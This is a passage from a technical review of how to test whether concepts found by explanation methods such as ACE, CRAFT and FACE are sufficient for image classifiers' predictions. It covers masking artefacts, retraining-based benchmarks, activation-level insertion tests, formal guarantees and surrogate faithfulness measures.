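The cut edges are also unusual. Suppose all the pixels in a segment have the value 200, and a simple filter outputs the difference between neighbouring pixels. The output is 0 inside the segment, but at the cut it is 83 against ACE's grey background (117) and 200 against a black one. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found strong activations in ResNet-50 along the border of a masked square. They suspect that the abrupt change triggers filters that respond to edges.

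Resizing a segment changes the scale of its texture. Enlarging a patch of zebra skin to four times its width turns stripes 8 pixels wide into stripes 32 pixels wide. ACE scores each segment after enlarging it to fill the frame, but a stitched image must fit several segments, so the network receives the same pattern at two scales.

Finally, a segment's outline can reveal what it shows. A round cut-out may still look like a wheel after someone has painted it grey.

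These are all forms of distribution shift, a difference between the test inputs and the images the network was trained on. A trigger rate is still accurate for the pictures tested, but the shift makes it harder to tell why the network responds as it does and to infer anything about photographs.

### Removing pixels, with and without retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect of distribution shift can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Five ResNet-50s trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way averaged 63.53%.

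The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most of the photographs, but the original network could not use it. Retraining recovered about 63 of the 76 points the network had lost. Carter, Jain and colleagues found a similar contrast when they gave Inception-V3 random pixels.

Hooker and colleagues based a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) on this finding. It uses an explanation method to rank the pixels in each training and test picture, replaces the highest-ranked ones, and trains new networks on the altered training pictures. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the ranking.

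The effect of retraining was tested on artificial data with 16 numbers per example, only four of which carried information about the label. The numbers were removed in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 uninformative numbers had been removed.

This example also shows that retraining can hide a model's dependence on some of its inputs. In the formula that generates the data, all 16 numbers share a common source of noise. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative numbers to cancel that noise in the other four, and the least-squares solution does give those 12 weight, so the original model depended on them. ROAR shows only that a new model can predict well without them.

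Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanation. Likewise, retraining on stitched images of concepts would show whether the segments contain enough information to identify the class, but not whether they were enough for the Inception-V3 model that ACE was meant to explain.

### Mazes, crosswords and cartons

Networks make systematic errors on damaged pictures. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) divided 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs into squares 16 pixels wide and blacked out more and more squares in each. ResNet-50's predictions moved towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of a picture was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original object. The predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant squares were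 blacked out first, so the loss of evidence can't be the main reason for the changes.

Missingness bias occurs when a network responds to the marks left by removing part of a picture. Vision transformers can avoid most of it because they can process a picture with some of its squares dropped. A small transformer, ViT-S, usually kept its prediction or changed to a related class when squares were dropped. It did less well when the squares were blacked out instead, but still better than ResNet-50.

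Several of the further tests by Jain and colleagues resemble the conditions of the stitching experiment:

- Inception-V3 showed the same bias as ResNet-50.
- Filling the squares with the average colour or with random colours gave similar results to black.
- Blurring the squares reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognise the objects in a fully blurred picture.
- Larger squares produced less bias.
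- Blacking out 50 SLIC segments, in pictures that had more than 130 of them, still affected ResNet-50 considerably.

Balasubramanian and Feizi found that removing random squares from images reduced ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most relevant squares first. They attribute this to the scattered black squares, which look like a maze, whereas the relevant squares tend to lie together. This suggests that the pattern of the holes can matter more than what they hide. A stitched image may be affected less, because it has a few pieces on one continuous background instead of dozens of separate holes.

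Missingness bias can also make an importance test useless. Jain and colleagues used LIME to rank the regions of each photograph and then blacked out the highest-ranked ones. ResNet-50 changed its predictions about equally fast whether the ranking came from LIME or was random. After they retrained it on images with half the squares missing, the test distinguished LIME's ranking from the random one. ACE's removal test was not affected to that degree, since it distinguished ACE's ranking from a random order.

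### When the holes reveal the class

Retraining creates another problem, because a new network can learn to classify images by which pixels are missing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels that an explanation method had marked for removal. The network saw none of the pictures' colour values but still reached an accuracy of almost 80%, compared with 85% for full pictures.

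They explain this using mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after removal and filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that is lost in the filled picture. If the fill is a flat colour, anyone can recover the mask from the picture, so the third term is zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

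The remedy is to make the filled pixels hard to spot. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and add a little noise. They call the test ROAD (RemOve And Debias). They ranked eight explanation methods with and without retraining. With a flat fill, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.09 when the least important were removed first. With the new fill, it rose to 0.84 and 0.94. They conclude that retraining is no longer necessary, which cuts computing time by about 99% and lets the test use the original network.

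This kind of leak is less of a concern for stitched images, because the original network could not have learned what the masks mean. But a segment's outline may still provide information if it follows a real contour that the network learned from photographs. VGG-19 could classify some of Baker and colleagues' silhouettes this way.

Later work found problems that ROAD had not solved. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting pixels without regard to their importance. One removes scattered random pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same area. The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

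| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Masking a rectangle can hide a whole bird, while masking scattered pixels leaves traces of every part, so explanation methods that produce smooth, connected regions have an advantage. Blurring an importance map improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, even though blurring can't add information about the network. A control for stitched images therefore needs the same number of pieces, with similar shapes and the same total area.

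### Filling, masking and dropping

Researchers don't agree on the best way to remove part of an image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes inpainting (painting in plausible content) and blurring as good candidates, but warns that the choice of inpainter or blur can cause problems. Concept methods also differ in how they remove regions. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) lists grey fill for ACE, inpainting for MCD, and masking for its successor HU-MCD.

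| Remedy | What it keeps | What it adds or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Grey fill (ACE) | The segment's pixels and the original network | Adds a flat area, cut edges and a visible outline |
| Inpainting (MCD) | The segment's pixels and the original network | Adds invented surroundings, perhaps including the deleted object |
| Masking inside the network (HU-MCD) | The segment's pixels and the trained weights | Adds padding around the segment and changes the calculation |
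| Dropping squares (vision transformers) | The trained weights and the squares' positions | Loses squares that the segment only partly covers |
| Retraining | The type of network | Replaces the network under test |
| Regenerating the image | The rest of the scene, approximately | Adds the generator's errors and associations |

Inpainting gives the most natural picture, but the generator may restore evidence for the class. If a sufficiency test keeps only a dog's ears, for example, the network might output the right breed because the generator painted in a snout. Xiao and colleagues avoided this risk when they removed objects.

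Balasubramanian and Feizi instead propose layer masking, which makes a convolutional network process only the visible region:

1. Before each layer, the program sets hidden positions to zero and then fills those next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours. It repeats this until the padding is as wide as the layer's filter.
2. The layer runs as usual.
3. Every output position that drew on at least one visible position counts as visible for the next layer.
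4. When the network finally averages its activations over the picture, the program divides by the visible share, so that a small region doesn't produce a weak signal merely because it is small.

In the earlier example, the padding next to a pixel of 200 would also be 200, so the edge filter would output 0 at the cut. With this method, ResNet-50 kept its top-1 accuracy above 70% when half of each image's 16-pixel squares were removed at random. DeiT transformers were still more robust.

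Half a photograph, however, is much larger than a few stitched segments. The last layers of ResNet-50 divide a picture into a 7 by 7 grid, so a segment 32 pixels wide covers about one cell. A filter three cells wide centred on that cell would receive mostly padding. Layer masking may therefore distort the network's response to small segments differently from grey fill, and would need to be tested at that size.

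Dropping squares from a transformer's input can also remove much of a small segment that should stay visible. Jain and colleagues drop a square if any part of it should be hidden. A patch 32 pixels wide that isn't aligned with the grid in either direction contains only one complete 16-pixel square, so three quarters of the patch would disappear.

### Regenerating the image with and without the concept

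Some concepts can't be pasted at all. Goyal and colleagues give the example of testing whether a classifier's "doctor" output depends on the doctor being a man. The ideal edit would replace him with a woman in the same clothes and the same position. They define the causal concept effect of a concept $C_0$, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent, as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0,f) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0=0)\big]$$

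Here $I$ is the image, $f(I)$ is the classifier's output, and $do$ marks an intervention. The subscript $g$ stands for the process that turns a list of concepts into an image. Photographing a street is one such process, and pasting a fixed picture of a car into a photograph is another. The same concept can have a different effect under each. A stitching experiment with an empty-background control measures a concept's effect under a third process, which places segments at random on grey.

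For natural images, Goyal and colleagues approximate the process with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from those numbers plus a label for the concept. Rebuilding the picture twice from the same numbers, once with the label on and once with it off, gives two pictures that should differ only in that concept.

The pictures may also differ in other ways. A generator trained on street scenes where cars and bicycles appear together may add a car when it adds a bicycle. Suppose a bicycle raises the classifier's output by 0.10 and a car raises it by 0.30. If the generator adds an unwanted car to half of the bicycle pictures, the measured effect of the bicycle is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25. Goyal and colleagues expect their method to reduce such confounding but probably not remove it.

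*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) applies regeneration to programs that detect unusual events in surveillance video. It regenerates the features an encoder extracts from the video, not the pixels. A graph of agents, actions and outcomes guides the generator, and deleting part of the graph should remove that content from the features. The paper measures the loss in AUC, the share of pairs of one unusual and one ordinary frame that a detector ranks correctly.

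| What the generator received | Loss in AUC across six detectors, in points |
|---|---|
| The complete graph | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| The graph without its outcomes and the events leading to them | 4.23 to 6.78 |
| The graph without an equal number of random nodes | −1.45 to 1.13 |

The first row compares regenerated features with the originals and shows that regeneration alone has very little effect. The other rows use the complete-graph version as their baseline, which cancels that effect. The random deletions moved the features about as far as the targeted ones did, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference either.

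The study also shows that a generator can create the effect it is used to measure. The researchers trained a second generator to make the targeted deletion look different from the complete version. With this generator, the targeted deletion kept its advantage over the random one for only one of the six detectors. The advantage reversed for two detectors, and the results were inconclusive for the other three.

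Their preferred method still has some of this problem because the component that converts the graph into instructions for the generator learns to distinguish targeted deletions from the complete graph. Without that training, targeted and random deletions had small, indistinguishable effects. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore interpret their figures as dependence on the content the graph controls, not as the effect of removing a concept. A similar test on images should at least include the same comparisons with an unchanged regeneration and with random deletions of the same size.

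### Can distribution shift explain a success?

Distribution shift can easily explain a failure on a stitched image, because there are 999 wrong classes and almost any disturbance can make one of them score highest. A high rate of correct predictions is harder to explain, because the disturbance would have to make the right class score highest each time.

This argument is very strong when applied to many classes at once. Suppose the network ignored the segments and responded only to the fact that the picture is a collage. Let $b_t$ be the share of collages it would then label as class $t$. These shares add up to 100% over all classes, so they average at most 5% across any 20 classes. Ghorbani and colleagues found trigger rates above 80% for 20 classes, which a general preference for some labels on artificial images can't explain.

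If a network tends to label damaged pictures "crossword puzzle", crossword concepts would appear sufficient whatever the segments showed. This tendency could account for a high rate in a single class, and the same could happen with maze and carton.

The disturbance could also combine with the content. For example, sharp cuts through black and white skin might make a pattern look more like a zebra's than it does in a photograph. The 5% limit doesn't apply here, because the effect depends on the segments.

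Evidence from text shows that unnatural inputs can make a part look more sufficient than it otherwise would. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) kept between 5% and 50% of the words in a text and measured how far a language model's confidence in its original answer fell. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the best of the random word selections they tried raised confidence by 1.54 points compared with the full text. For models also trained on texts with missing words, the best selection from the same search lowered confidence by 15.38 points. The other datasets showed no large change.

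It may be easier to find a selection of segments or pixels that pushes the classifier's confidence to an extreme when the input is unlike the training data. Stitching is less prone to this problem than the pixel searches on single photographs, because it draws segments at random instead of searching for the best combination.

Hase and colleagues also make the more basic objection that a model's output for an unfamiliar input may depend on the random numbers that training started from, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. For one trained model, the cause of a changed output is still clear, since the experimenter changed the input. Researchers can check for this dependence on the starting numbers by training the same network several times from different starting points. If every copy classifies scattered zebra skin as "zebra" at a similar rate,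 the result is unlikely to be an accident of one network.

### A controlled test

A better stitching experiment would use five sets of pictures for each class:

- segments of the top-ranked concepts
- segments of the lowest-ranked concepts
- random segments from photographs of the class
- segments from other classes
- the background alone

The four sets with segments should match in the number, area, shape and position of those segments. A sixth set could keep the outlines of the top-ranked segments but fill them with a flat colour, to measure what the outlines contribute.

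The experimenter would then repeat the whole test on backgrounds of grey, black, random noise and blurred photographs, with the segments at half, normal and double size. At 100 pictures for each combination of background and size, the four sets with segments come to 4,800 pictures per class, or 480,000 for 100 classes. The networks should include several separately trained copies of Inception-V3, another convolutional network and a vision transformer.

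The following table gives invented trigger rates on a grey background for four classes that the original experiment would have reported as equally successful.

| Contents of the picture | Zebra | Liner | Jigsaw puzzle | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked concepts | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Lowest-ranked concepts | 2% | 6% | 75% | 77% |
| Random segments of the class | 25% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
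| Segments of other classes | 1% | 1% | 74% | 76% |
| Background alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Only the zebra column supports both the concepts and their ranking. The rate is 79 points higher with the top-ranked segments than with segments of other classes, and 55 points higher than with random pieces of zebra photographs.

For the liner, scattered pieces are enough for the prediction, but the top-ranked pieces work no better than random ones. Comparing them only with the lowest-ranked concepts would have hidden this, perhaps because those concepts are mostly sky and water.

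In the jigsaw column, almost any set of cut-out pieces produces the label. The advantage of 6 points over segments of other classes has a margin of error of about 12 points with 100 pictures in each set, so it could easily be chance. The envelope has a different problem, since the network outputs "envelope" for the grey background by itself. (A flat background is a single picture, so its rate can only be 0% or 100%.)

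Testing the zebra stripes on the other backgrounds would show whether the result depends on the grey fill. If the rate were 80% on grey, 78% on black and 74% on noise, the choice of fill would hardly matter. If it fell to 15% on everything but grey, the stripes would be enough only when combined with that grey. A drop only on the blurred photographs would be harder to interpret, because blurred scenery can still contain evidence for other classes.

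A class that fails, such as the police van, needs one more comparison, with the whole van cut out and placed on the same background at the same scale. If the network recognises only 5% of these vans, we can't infer anything about structure from its failure on the scattered pieces. If it recognises 90%, the background is not the obstacle, and the network fails on the pieces because either their arrangement is lost or too much of the van is missing.

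## Sufficiency inside the network

Blank backgrounds and cut edges are a problem only for experiments that edit pixels. An experimenter can avoid them by running an ordinary photograph through the first part of the network, editing the activations at one layer, and running the remaining layers on the result. Each concept is then a direction in the activations. The experimenter keeps only some of these directions and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

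### Recovering the prediction from concept scores

An early measure of this kind is the completeness score, proposed by Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. For each part of an image, the program multiplies the activations by each concept vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The results, written $v_c(x)$ for image $x$, show how strongly each part matches each concept. A learned function $g$ turns these numbers back into a full set of activations, which the rest of the network classifies:

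$$\eta(c) = \frac{\sup_g \Pr_{x,y}\big[y = \arg\max_k h_k(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{\Pr_{x,y}\big[y = \arg\max_k h_k(a(x))\big] - a_r}$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $a(x)$ are the original activations, $h_k$ computes the logit of class $k$ from them, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. $\sup_g$ takes the highest accuracy that any $g$ can achieve. If a network is right 80% of the time on ten classes, and 66% of the time when given only the concept scores, completeness is (66 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 0.8.

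*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* calls concepts sufficient if their scores contain all the information needed to recover the model's output. This statistical sense of sufficiency differs from the claim that adding a concept produces the prediction, because a concept's absence is also information.

A formula from Feng and colleagues makes the difference visible. For a single concept $c(x)$ that is present (+1) or absent (−1), and a classifier $h(x)$ that outputs one class (+1) or the other (−1), the best achievable accuracy is

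$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\big| \cdot \Pr(c(x) = \ell)$$

Suppose the classes are "zebra" and "not zebra", and the concept is wheels. Wheels appear in 40 of 100 pictures, and the network labels 4 of those 40 "zebra". It labels 54 of the 60 pictures without wheels "zebra". If "zebra" counts as 1 and "not zebra" as −1, the average label is −0.8 with wheels and 0.8 without. The accuracy is therefore 0.9, and the completeness, measured against the network's own outputs, is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Wheels get a high score for a zebra detector even though they are evidence against zebras. The absolute value removes the sign, since $g$ can learn that wheels mean "not zebra".

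The learned function is itself a small neural network with 500 hidden units, so it can also hide gaps in the concepts by filling them. In the extreme case, the concepts need not mean anything. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that a new linear layer can approximately reproduce the original classifier from enough concept directions, even random ones. This is possible because 512 random directions almost always allow an exact reconstruction of 512 activations.

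ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory. It adds the concepts one at a time, records how much each raises completeness, and averages over all possible orders. Interchangeable concepts get equal shares, so three duplicate concepts for the ocean would split the credit instead of each looking unnecessary. Yeh and colleagues also define a single-class version that uses only images of that class.

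These shares do not show which concepts are sufficient. In the crude fire-engine classifier from earlier, red paint adds 6 points, a ladder 10 and wheels 4. Here, a set of concepts gets a value of 1 if its total reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

| Threshold | Ladder's share | Red paint's share | Wheels' share | Is the ladder sufficient? | Is the ladder necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
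| 10 points | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Yes | No |
| 11 points | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | No | Yes |

With a threshold of 10 points, the ladder is sufficient by itself but not necessary, because paint and wheels together are also sufficient. With a threshold of 11, the ladder is necessary, but it is sufficient only in combination with paint or wheels. Each concept's share is the same under both thresholds.

### Adding concepts to an empty layer

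To produce an insertion curve, the experimenter sets all concepts at a layer to zero, adds them back in order of importance, and records the network's accuracy after each addition. This method needs no learned function to fill gaps.

The methods that use this test mostly find their concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation. The program collects the activations of many image crops in a table $A$, with one row per crop, and approximates it as

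$$A \approx UW^\top$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and $U$ records how strongly each concept appears in each crop. All entries are zero or positive, so concepts can only add to one another. The activations must also be non-negative. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that this holds for any network that uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies this factorisation repeatedly to split concepts into sub-concepts, and ranks concepts with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from varying each concept. In its best-known example, a ResNet50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts are dirt and ski pants, presumably because people in training photographs wore such clothes to shovel snow. This plausibly explains the error,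 but a high Sobol index doesn't show that dirt and ski pants alone would be enough for the network to predict "shovel".

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, noticed that activations rebuilt from the concepts can resemble the originals closely and still lead to a different prediction. They started from images that ResNet-34 classified correctly. When they replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions, the network was right on only 40% of the train images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. FACE therefore minimises two quantities together:

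$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^\top\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\Vert\,h(UW^\top)\big)$$

The first is the reconstruction error. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities move, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The insertion score is the area under the accuracy curve divided by the number of concepts, here 25. If accuracy is zero at the start and each image stays correct once the network gets it right, a score of $s$ means that restoring the correct prediction takes an average of $25.5 - 25s$ concepts. A score of 0.93 therefore corresponds to an average of 2.25 concepts, not to 93% accuracy with a few concepts. The table applies this conversion to the results for ResNet-34 on 10,000 correctly classified images from ten ImageNet classes. ICE is an earlier factorisation method.

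| Method | Insertion score | Implied number of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 8.2 |
| ICE | 0.908 | 2.8 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 2.2 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 1.3 |

One to three factorised concepts are typically sufficient for ResNet-34's predictions when added to an otherwise empty layer. ACE's lower score is weak evidence about its concepts in images, because its clusters were not designed to sum to the original activations.

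The ranking of the methods is less certain than the overall result. On MobileNetV2, ICE scored 0.916 and CRAFT 0.886, the reverse of their order on ResNet-34. The divergence penalty is also unlikely to explain FACE's lead. In a sweep over penalty strengths on the same number of ImageNet images, the divergence was 0.302 at every strength from $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-5}$, and higher at all the stronger settings. Bhusal and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for ImageNet in some of their other tests, so the penalty in those tests was apparently too weak to reduce the divergence. The starting values for the factorisation mattered much more. For the class "golf", replacing random starting values with structured ones raised the insertion score from 0.92 to 0.98, a larger difference than that between CRAFT and FACE.

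A small number of sufficient concepts is also less surprising at this depth than it would be at the pixel level. The test edits the output of ResNet-34's last convolutional layers, after which the network only averages over positions and applies one linear layer. Each position in that output already depends on a large part of the photograph, so a single direction can respond to a whole garbage truck, with the wheels under the body. Inserting that direction restores the arrangement as well as the parts, so the concept may be nearly equivalent to the class itself.

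A useful control would be to insert a single direction pointing towards the class's average activations. If this scored as well as FACE's top concept, the high score would show that the class is easy to trigger from this layer, not that FACE had found the right parts. Bhusal and colleagues compare the methods with one another but not with such a direction or random ones.

### Moving concepts between images

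An empty layer corresponds to a blank background, and moving concepts from one image's activations into another's corresponds to pasting into a host photograph. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, moved concepts this way in an Xception network that detects manipulated faces. They split the activations of a late layer into the strengths of 16 concepts and a base at which every concept detector is exactly at its threshold. They then combined one image's base with another's concept strengths.

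After the transfer, the network's prediction matched that of the image supplying the concepts 87.34% of the time. Some pairs would match without the transfer, because the only possible predictions are real and fake. If half of the pairs had the same prediction to begin with, and all of those kept it, the transfer changed the prediction in about 75% of the remaining pairs. That is still a strong effect, and it occurs despite whatever evidence the receiving image contains. However, the experiment transfers all 16 concepts at once, so it shows that the full set is usually sufficient but doesn't show whether any single concept is.

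Vanian and colleagues also corrected the predictions for 99.8% of misclassified images by adding or removing selected concepts. This is weaker evidence for sufficiency because they chose each edit to reverse the prediction.

### Proving that activations are enough

Insertion and transfer test only particular values for the rest of the layer. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) instead prove in *OPTIMUS-Prime* that certain activations guarantee the prediction whatever values the others take. This is the strongest of the three claims about sufficiency, applied to a layer instead of an image. Their "concepts" are single activations, which may not correspond to anything a person could name.

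The proof requires that only a linear layer follows and that every activation lies between 0 and 1. Each logit is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, called the bias. For the predicted class and a rival $k$, let $\Delta_q^{(k)}$ be the weight of activation $q$ for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival, and let $\delta^{(k)}$ be the difference between their biases. The lead over the rival is

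$$\delta^{(k)} + \sum_q x_q \Delta_q^{(k)}$$

Now hold the activations in a set $S$ at their values $x_q^*$ in the photograph and let the others vary freely. A free activation with a positive $\Delta$ does the most damage at 0, where it contributes nothing. One with a negative $\Delta$ does the most damage at 1, where it contributes $\Delta$. Each can reach its worst value independently of the others, so the smallest possible lead is

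$$\Gamma_k(S) = \sum_{q \notin S} \min\big(0, \Delta_q^{(k)}\big) + \sum_{q \in S} \Delta_q^{(k)} x_q^* + \delta^{(k)}$$

The set guarantees the prediction exactly when $\Gamma_k(S)$ is positive for every rival class. If it is zero or negative for some rival, the worst values are a counterexample.

Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat", the only rival is "dog", and the biases are equal. Three activations respond to whiskers, pointed ears and a long snout. Their values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and their $\Delta$s are 4, 2 and −6. The full lead is 3.6 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 4.6. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which "cat" wins when the free activations take uniformly random values between 0 and 1.

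| Held fixed | Lead with the others at zero | Worst-case lead | "Cat" wins with random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 3.6 | −2.4 | 77% |
| Ears | 1.6 | −4.4 | 60% |
| Snout | −0.6 | −0.6 | 98% |
| Whiskers and ears | 5.2 | −0.8 | 87% |
| Whiskers and snout | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |
| Ears and snout | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

Whiskers alone pass an insertion test and produce the cat prediction in most random cases, but they don't guarantee it. Even whiskers and ears together fail if the snout activation rises to 1. Every set that guarantees the prediction here includes the snout, whose activation is low. A guarantee requires both evidence for the class and the absence of evidence for its rival. This is quite different from what people usually mean by the features that make a picture a cat.

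To find a minimal set, the program starts with all activations and removes them one at a time, as long as every worst-case lead stays positive. The result depends on the order of removal. In the example, removing the whiskers first leaves ears and snout, while removing the ears first leaves whiskers and snout.

Hoarau and colleagues tried three removal rules on a small convolutional network they had trained to distinguish cats, dogs and birds. Its last layer produces 512 activations for each image.

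| Removal rule | Average size of the guaranteed set | Share of all activations | Time per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the smallest lead as large as possible | 353.8 | 69% | 331 ms |
| Remove the smallest total contribution first | 372.0 | 73% | 6.2 ms |
| Remove in the original order | 434.4 | 85% | 5.0 ms |

These sizes are upper limits, because the program doesn't try every combination. Still, a set that is always enough appears to need most of the layer, while the insertion curves suggest that a few directions are usually enough. The two results come from different networks and count different things, so their ratio isn't meaningful, but we would expect a gap in this direction from the cat example.

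The gap would probably be wider in a standard ImageNet network, where a set must rule out 999 rival classes instead of two. On artificial data with eight variables, the average guaranteed set grew from about 5.6 variables with four classes to 6.9 with eight. Standard networks also use ReLU, which has no upper limit, so a free activation with a higher weight for any rival than for the predicted class could grow until that rival had the higher score. The guaranteed set would have to include every activation except those whose weight is highest for the predicted class. Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating limits from sampled data instead, which makes the guarantee statistical.

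Part of the gap is an artefact of treating activations as independent. Hoarau and colleagues observed that several activations in their network often encode the same thing. Even if ten of them always rise and fall together in real images, the worst case can have nine at 0 and one at 1. The set then has to fix activations to rule out combinations that might never occur.

### Kumar and Ahuja's check with random concepts

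Kumar and Ahuja think tests that delete concepts are unreliable, and their objections apply equally to adding concepts to an empty layer. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely and may alter other concepts. The edited activations may also be unlike any that real images produce, and a highly non-linear model can behave unpredictably on them.

The second objection is weaker for edits to the last hidden layer than for edits to pixels. Only a linear layer follows, so the logits change in proportion to the edit rather than erratically. The edit might still produce a combination of activations that would never otherwise occur.

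Their alternative is to compare the network's outputs with those of a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the outputs from the explanation. SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness) uses the sum that a person would have to do when reading the explanation:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the strength of concept $k$ of class $i$ in the image, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance. SURF measures the average error of the logits and the error of the probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the share of probability that the surrogate gives to the wrong classes. For example, replacing probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.2.

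Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose relative quality they knew. The best possible explanation uses the weights of the network's own last layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concept directions too. The network was a ResNet-50 retrained on Caltech-101, a set of objects in 101 classes. The first three columns of figures show how often each surrogate reproduced the network's top prediction.

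| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | ICE's surrogate | SURF | Probability misplaced by SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 86.2% |
| Random concepts and importances | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 88.3% |

ConceptSHAP's surrogate does far better with random concepts than with the network's own weights, which is a serious failure. ICE's surrogate does worse with random concepts, as it should, but randomizing the importances has no effect because the surrogate never uses them.

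The ConceptSHAP result needs some caution. Its surrogate has to learn its reconstruction, and when Kumar and Ahuja trained it with a different loss, it scored about 6% in all three cases, so it still didn't distinguish good concepts from random ones but no longer favored the random ones. The test also gives the learned function a single concept strength for one class at a time, whereas the original method uses concepts shared by all classes. A function that reproduces the network's outputs from its own weights does exist, so the 9.0% must reflect poor training.

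SURF's perfect score on the first row is guaranteed, because its formula is the network's last layer written another way. Its response to random changes is more informative. Random importances barely harm the top predictions, but they make the other probabilities almost completely wrong.

The benchmark used five concepts per class and tested seven methods, but not ACE. Besides methods already described, it tested CDISCO, which finds directions by singular value decomposition; MCD and HU-MCD, which represent each concept with several directions; and a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features.

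| Method | ResNet-50: top prediction matched | ResNet-50: probability misplaced | Inception-V3: top prediction matched | Inception-V3: probability misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 19.5% | 72.0% | 22.6% |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 38.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MCD | 99.4% | 42.6% | 89.1% | 32.7% |
| ICE | 98.9% | 62.8% | 50.3% | 59.5% |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 87.8% | 8.4% | 65.2% |
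| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 88.2% | 9.7% | 75.4% |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 93.2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of these methods is faithful to the network. This is a fair warning against adding up the importances in an explanation and expecting to get the network's output. As a ranking of the methods it is less fair, because CRAFT's Sobol indices measure shares of variation and ICE's TCAV scores count signs, and neither was meant to serve as a weight in a sum. For MCD, by contrast, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances themselves, using the network's last-layer weights.

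SURF also doesn't test sufficiency directly, since it removes nothing. If a linear explanation reproduced the logits accurately, adding up the concepts' contributions would show which ones are sufficient, as with the crude fire-engine classifier. But the errors are large for most of these methods, so such sums can't be trusted, and a concept's high importance still has to be checked by intervening on the network.

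### Whether the results carry over to images

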